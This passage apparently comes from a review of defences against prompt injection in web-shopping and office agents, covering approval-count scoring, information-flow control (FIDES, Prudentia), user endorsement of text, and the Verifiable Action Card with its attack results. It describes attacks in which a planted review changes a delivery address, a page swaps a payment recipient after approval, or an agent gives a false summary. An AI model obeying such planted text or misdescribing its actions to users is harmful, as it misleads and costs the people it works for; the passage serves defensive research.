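Suppose an agent attempts ten shopping tasks. It completes six without approval, two with one approval each and one with five approvals, and fails the last. Its score is 60% for *k* = 0, 80% for *k* = 1 and 90% for *k* = 5. For a user who would tolerate one interruption per purchase, the relevant score is 80%. Zverev and colleagues used this measure to compare SPIDES with the other defences, after adding approval requests to those defences so that all gave the same protection. SPIDES generally completed the most tasks when few approvals were allowed.

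Kolluri and colleagues found that information-flow control can reduce approvals, because actions that the harness has verified as complying with the rules no longer need them. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, a basic version cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

The paper's own agent, Prudentia, did better because its model has access to the labels and rules and can take them into account when planning. Before it looks at hidden text, it has to explain why it needs the text and list what it will do next. Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, the system it builds on. It needed no approvals on WASP's tasks, but none of those tasks require the agent to base its actions on untrusted text.

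Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text, after which the harness treats it as trusted. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. In the headphone shop, endorsing the review would let the agent read it and click Buy without asking again. But the user would have to read the review carefully, because the harness would also trust the sentence about the delivery address if they missed it. Kolluri and colleagues did not add a shortcut for private information, because whether it is safe to share depends heavily on the situation.

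#### Accurate requests

An approval request doesn't protect even a careful user if its description of the action is misleading. The Verifiable Action Card, by Irshad and colleagues, therefore bases its description on the action the browser is about to carry out. Just before the agent submits a form, ordinary code reads details such as the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself. It doesn't rely on the model's explanation of the action or on the button's label to determine what the button does.

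The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, and its default choice is to deny the action. It warns the user about outside recipients and amounts that the user never mentioned. After the user approves, the harness checks the outgoing request and cancels it if the recipient or amount has changed. In the reviewer's attack, the card would show the new delivery address as it appears in the form, even if the model described the step as part of the checkout.

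The researchers tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks. The table combines results from five models.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary approval request | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A program stood in for real users. It approved ordinary requests that did not look alarming, and when shown the card, it rejected every action with a warning. The card did not warn about every attack. In one, the page showed the right recipient until the program approved the payment, then swapped in another. Only the final check of the outgoing request stopped it. For attacks that did trigger a warning, the 0% assumes that the user heeds it, and we don't know how many people would. The 72% also depends on how well the program imitates a real user.

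The card also appeared about once per ordinary task. Low-risk actions need only one tap, which makes the card less tiresome but may encourage people to tap without reading. Irshad and colleagues say a study with real users should measure this. They also note that the card doesn't prevent attacks that don't involve submitting anything, such as a review that leads the agent to give the user a false summary.

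SPIDES could be combined with the card, using SPIDES to determine when the harness asks the user for approval and the card to determine what the user sees. If the user asked the agent to buy the headphones only if reviewers find them comfortable, SPIDES would still interrupt at Buy, but the user could check the price and delivery address before approving.
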